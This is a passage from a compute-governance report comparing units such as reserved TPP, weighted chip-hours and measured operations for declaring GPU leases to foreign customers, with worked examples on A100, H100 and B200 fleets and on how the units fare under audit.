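| Unit | 1,000 A100s | 1,000 H100s | 1,000 B200s | All three leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
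| Reserved TPP (millions) | 5.0 | 15.8 | 36.0 | 56.8 |
| Raw chip-hours (millions) | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 6.48 |
| Performance-weighted chip-hours (millions of H100-hours) | 0.68 | 2.16 | 4.91 | 7.75 |
| Operations at an assumed 40% (10^24) | 0.97 | 3.08 | 7.00 | 11.05 |
| Operations as measured (10^24) | 1.33 | 0.77 | 3.50 | 5.60 |

The three leases are equal in raw chip-hours. In reserved TPP, weighted chip-hours and operations at 40%, the H100 lease is about 3.2 times the size of the A100 lease, and the B200 lease is about 7.2 times the size. The proportions match because all three measures are based on the chips' peak rates and the leases last equally long. A government that declared all three measures would mostly be repeating the same information.

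When operations are measured rather than assumed, the H100 lease drops from second place to last, because chips that answer queries spend most of their time waiting for data. The measured total is half the assumed one. If a treaty limited foreign leases to 10^25 operations, this country would be over the limit according to the fourth row and well under it according to the fifth.

### Where the ratings come from

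Four of the five rows depend on the chips' ratings, which are easy to copy wrongly. NVIDIA's A100 datasheet lists each dense rate first and the higher sparse rate second. The datasheet for the DGX B200, a machine with eight of the newer chips, lists them in the opposite order (NVIDIA, 2026). Someone who copied the first 8-bit figure from each sheet would rate a B200 at 14.4 times an A100, when the correct ratio is 7.2.

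The DGX B200 datasheet also advertises "72 petaFLOPS of training performance". That is the machine's 8-bit rate with sparsity, or 9,000 trillion OP/s per chip, which is four times the dense 16-bit rate. The datasheet doesn't list a 16-bit rate. NVIDIA's page for the eight-chip HGX boards lists one of 36 petaFLOPS, but this also includes sparsity and has to be halved to get the dense rate.

SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists the dense 16-bit rate directly, as 2,250 trillion OP/s. According to Lockwood, the HGX version reaches this rate when configured at 1,000 watts, so chips that a provider set to a lower power might not reach it. If the country's B200s were the faster version in Nvidia's GB200 racks, every B200 figure in the table except the raw chip-hours would be 11% higher.

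Even the H100's rating has changed slightly. NVIDIA (2022) announced the chip with a preliminary dense 16-bit peak of 1,000 trillion OP/s, about 1% above the final figure. The parties to an agreement could avoid all these problems by publishing one table of ratings, with a line for each version of each chip, and using it for both inventories and leases.

### Choosing a weight for chip-hours

The weighted figures come from this formula:

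weighted chip-hours = sum of (hours on a model × its rating / rating of an H100)

Dividing the 7.75 million H100-hours by the 2,160 hours in the period gives an average capacity of about 3,590 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from peak dense 8-bit performance because leading AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers for training and answering queries. For this fleet, weights based on 16-bit peaks, 8-bit peaks and TPP are almost identical.

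The term "8-bit" can still mislead, because chips may handle 8-bit integers and 8-bit floating-point numbers at different speeds. NVIDIA's HGX page lists an 8-bit floating-point rate of 72 petaFLOPS for both a board of eight B200s and a board of eight B300s. For 8-bit integers, the B200 board's rate is also 72, but the B300 board's is 3. If this country bought B300s and weighted them by their 8-bit integer rate, its declarations would count them at one twenty-fourth of their 8-bit floating-point rate.

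A bigger question is whether to use peak rates at all. Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy for real performance. For one language model with 1.8 trillion parameters, NVIDIA's projections for the DGX B200 put a B200 at three times the speed of an H100 in training and 15 times its speed in answering queries with little delay. The B200 customer's 2.16 million chip-hours would count as 4.9 million H100-hours by peak rate, 6.5 million by the training projection and 32 million by the query-answering projection.

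The factor of 15 comes from the manufacturer and applies to one model under demanding conditions, so it would be a poor basis for a treaty. But independent estimates also suggest that peak rates understate how fast new chips are improving at some tasks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Peak rates are still the safer default weights for a declaration. If the declaration also lists the unweighted hours on each chip model, readers who care mainly about agents could apply other weights.

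### Reconciling the leases with the inventory

The next table compares the leases with everything the fleet could supply in 90 days. The country still has to explain the remainder as its own use, idle time or chips out of service.

| Unit | Whole fleet | Leased abroad | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved TPP (millions) | 388.0 | 56.8 | 331.2 |
| Raw chip-hours (millions) | 54.00 | 6.48 | 47.52 |
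| Weighted chip-hours (millions of H100-hours) | 52.97 | 7.75 | 45.22 |
| Operations at an assumed 40% (10^24) | 75.46 | 11.05 | 64.41 |
| Operations as measured (10^24) | at most 188.6 | 5.6 | at most 183.0 |

Foreigners lease 12% of the fleet by raw chip-hours and 14.6% by TPP or weighted hours. The second share is higher because B200s make up a third of the leased chips but only a fifth of the inventory.

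A raw total can balance even if a provider lies about which chips it leased. Suppose it reports the B200 lease as a second lease of A100s and says that the B200s stayed at home. The country would still declare 6.48 million chip-hours leased and 47.52 million remaining. But the weighted total would use the A100's weight, and 4.2 million H100-hours of foreign computing would be missing from the declaration. To catch the lie, an auditor would have to check the machine type on the customer's bill or check whether the B200s were actually at home.

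The fourth row balances only because the same 40% applies to both the fleet and the leases. If domestic users run their chips at 25%, the remainder overstates the computing they did.

For measured operations, the fleet figure is only an upper limit, calculated at the 16-bit peak. The remainder of up to 183 × 10^24 operations includes about 22 × 10^24 that the leased chips could have performed but didn't. That unused capacity alone would be enough for a secret training run twice the EU threshold.

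Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates, in H100-equivalents, of the compute that leading AI developers use, as distinct from the compute they own. This country owns about 24,500 H100-equivalents and has about 20,900 left for its own use during the leases.

### Changing one thing at a time

Each row below changes one feature of the original leases. Reserved TPP is the highest amount leased at any one time, and the totals use the same units as before.

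| Change | Reserved TPP | Raw chip-hours | Weighted chip-hours | Operations at 40% | Operations as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 6.48 | 7.75 | 11.05 | 5.60 |
| Chips idle half the time | 56.8 | 6.48 | 7.75 | 11.05 | 2.80 |
| B200s replace the leased A100s halfway | 87.8 | 6.48 | 9.87 | 14.06 | 6.69 |
| Nine days, with up to ten times the chips | 388.0 | 5.40 | 5.30 | 7.55 | 3.85 |
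| 8-bit work instead of 16-bit | 56.8 | 6.48 | 7.75 | 22.09 | 11.21 |

**Idle chips.** If the customers leave their chips idle half the time and otherwise work as before, only the measured operations fall. The other declarations are still correct, because the provider kept the chips available and couldn't rent them to anyone else. The fourth figure would halve too if the rules applied the 40% to active hours instead of billed hours. A power meter could help confirm the idle time. NVIDIA gives a maximum of about 14.3 kilowatts for a machine with eight B200s, so the 125 machines in this lease could draw up to 1.8 megawatts when busy. They should draw much less when idle.

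**Moving a customer to newer chips.** On the 46th day, the provider moves the A100 customer to 1,000 B200s from the country's own stock. The customer's reserved capacity rises from 5 million to 36 million TPP, and the weighted hours and operations also rise. The measured figure for operations assumes that the customer's utilisation falls to 20% on the new chips. The raw total of chip-hours doesn't change, but if the declaration has a line for each chip model, readers can see that 1.08 million of the customer's hours moved from the A100 line to the B200 line.

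If this customer were Chinese and the only one at its data centre, the upgrade would also take the site past the 12 million TPP threshold in the US remote-access rule, even though the number of chips stayed the same.

**A short, large lease.** The country can lease ten times as many A100s and H100s for nine days, but only five times as many B200s, because it has only 5,000. These leases take up the entire fleet, leaving nothing for domestic users during the nine days. Reserved capacity rises almost sevenfold, to 388 million TPP. Every other figure falls, because the B200 customer gets five times the chips for a tenth of the time.

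A quarterly report in chip-hours would give the opposite impression, because the hours leased abroad fall from 6.48 million to 5.40 million and the remainder grows to 48.6 million. Reserved capacity averaged over the 90 days also falls, to 38.8 million TPP, about a third below the original leases. Readers would need the peak reserved capacity or the lease dates to see that foreign customers had taken over the fleet.

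**Lower precision.** All three chips have an 8-bit peak about twice their 16-bit peak. If the customers switch to 8-bit numbers and achieve the same utilisation, the measured operations double. The assumed figure doubles only if the provider knows about the switch and uses the 8-bit peak. If it keeps using the 16-bit peak, it declares 11.05 × 10^24 operations, although at 40% utilisation the chips would have performed 22.09 × 10^24. The provider can declare capacity or chip-hours without knowing the number format.

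The A100 does 8-bit arithmetic only on integers, while the H100 and B200 can also do it on floating-point numbers. A declaration that counted only floating-point operations would leave out all 2.7 × 10^24 of the A100 customer's operations. Moving to 4-bit numbers would complicate the declaration further, because the H100 doesn't have a 4-bit mode.

If two providers in the country each supply half of every lease, all five national totals and all five remainders stay the same. But each provider's figures are half as large, which matters if a rule applies to providers or sites separately. Suppose all the customers are Chinese and each lease has its own data centre. At one site, the H100 lease supplies 15.8 million TPP, which is above the US threshold. Split between two unlinked sites, it supplies 7.9 million at each, which is below the threshold. The B200 lease would still exceed the threshold,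 with 18 million TPP at each site. If the second provider were in another country, each government would declare only half of each lease.

### How the units do on the three tests

The scores below are for this fleet, whose customers rent whole chips for fixed dates.

| Unit | Can an auditor check it? | Does it handle old and new chips? | Does it add up with the inventory? | Records to open first |
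|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved TPP | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a given moment | Lease contract and list of machines |
| Raw chip-hours | Yes | No | Yes, over a period | Allocation logs and invoices |
| Weighted chip-hours | Yes | Yes | Yes, over a period | Allocation logs and table of ratings |
| Operations at an assumed 40% | Partly | Yes | Yes, but only by convention | Allocation logs, ratings and the rule that sets the 40% |
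| Operations as measured | Not reliably | Yes, within one number format | No, only a ceiling | Chip counters, power readings and the customer's training logs |

Weighted chip-hours pass all three tests, but they don't show that the chips stood idle, and they make the nine-day takeover of the fleet look smaller than the original leases. A figure that passes the tests is checkable and consistent, but it may not give regulators the information they need.

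Reserved TPP does almost as well here, partly because the fleet has no Rubins and all the customers have fixed reservations. Rubins would distort weighted chip-hours too if the weights came from TPP.

An auditor can check the hours and ratings behind the 40% estimate, but not the 40% itself, because it is a convention. In the example, the estimate understates the A100 customer's work by 27% and gives four times the true figure for the H100 customer. Measuring operations would correct both errors, but only if an auditor could trust the chips' counters or the power readings.

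### What the real cases have in common

The rules, proposals and accounting systems that already use these units were designed for different purposes.

| Case | What it counts | Purpose | Who reports | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule | Reserved TPP | Restrict certain foreign customers' computing power | Chip supplier or data-centre operator | Before supplying more than the threshold |
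| EU AI Act | Operations per model | Identify models that may pose systemic risks | Model developer | Within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold |
| Compute provisioning audit (proposed) | Operations, estimated from chip-hours | Limit the operations supplied to foreign customers | Cloud provider | Twice a year, after use |
| LHC computing grid | Benchmark-weighted core-hours | Credit countries for the computing they supply | Computing site | Monthly, after use |
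| Compute accounting (proposed) | Chip-hours or operations | Find undeclared work | Chip operator, with checks by inspectors | After use |

Nearly all of these methods need a table of ratings, taken either from specifications, as in the US rule, or from a benchmark, as on the grid. The exception is the EU's architecture-based method, which ignores the hardware. All of the methods also need a date or a period. The US rule uses a single moment, the grid uses a month, and the EU uses the whole of a model's training.

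When the three customers sign, their providers can state the 56.8 million TPP with certainty, but the 6.48 million chip-hours are only planned. If the H100 customer cancelled after 30 days, it would have used 0.72 million chip-hours instead of 2.16 million. The US rule depends on what an exporter knows at the time of the transaction, as Morrison Foerster explains, so it has to use a figure available by then.

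Which figures are available also depends on who has to report. Under the US rule, a later change of use can pass the reporting duty to someone who had no part in the original export. That person may not have the first owner's records, but can still count the chips and look up their ratings.

Whether people are tempted to understate or overstate their compute depends on the purpose of the declaration. A provider close to the US threshold might list B200s from a GB200 rack at 36,000 TPP each instead of 40,000, while a site earning credit on the LHC grid would gain by rating its chips too high. An inspector should therefore check suspiciously low ratings first when enforcing a limit, and high ones first when awarding credit.
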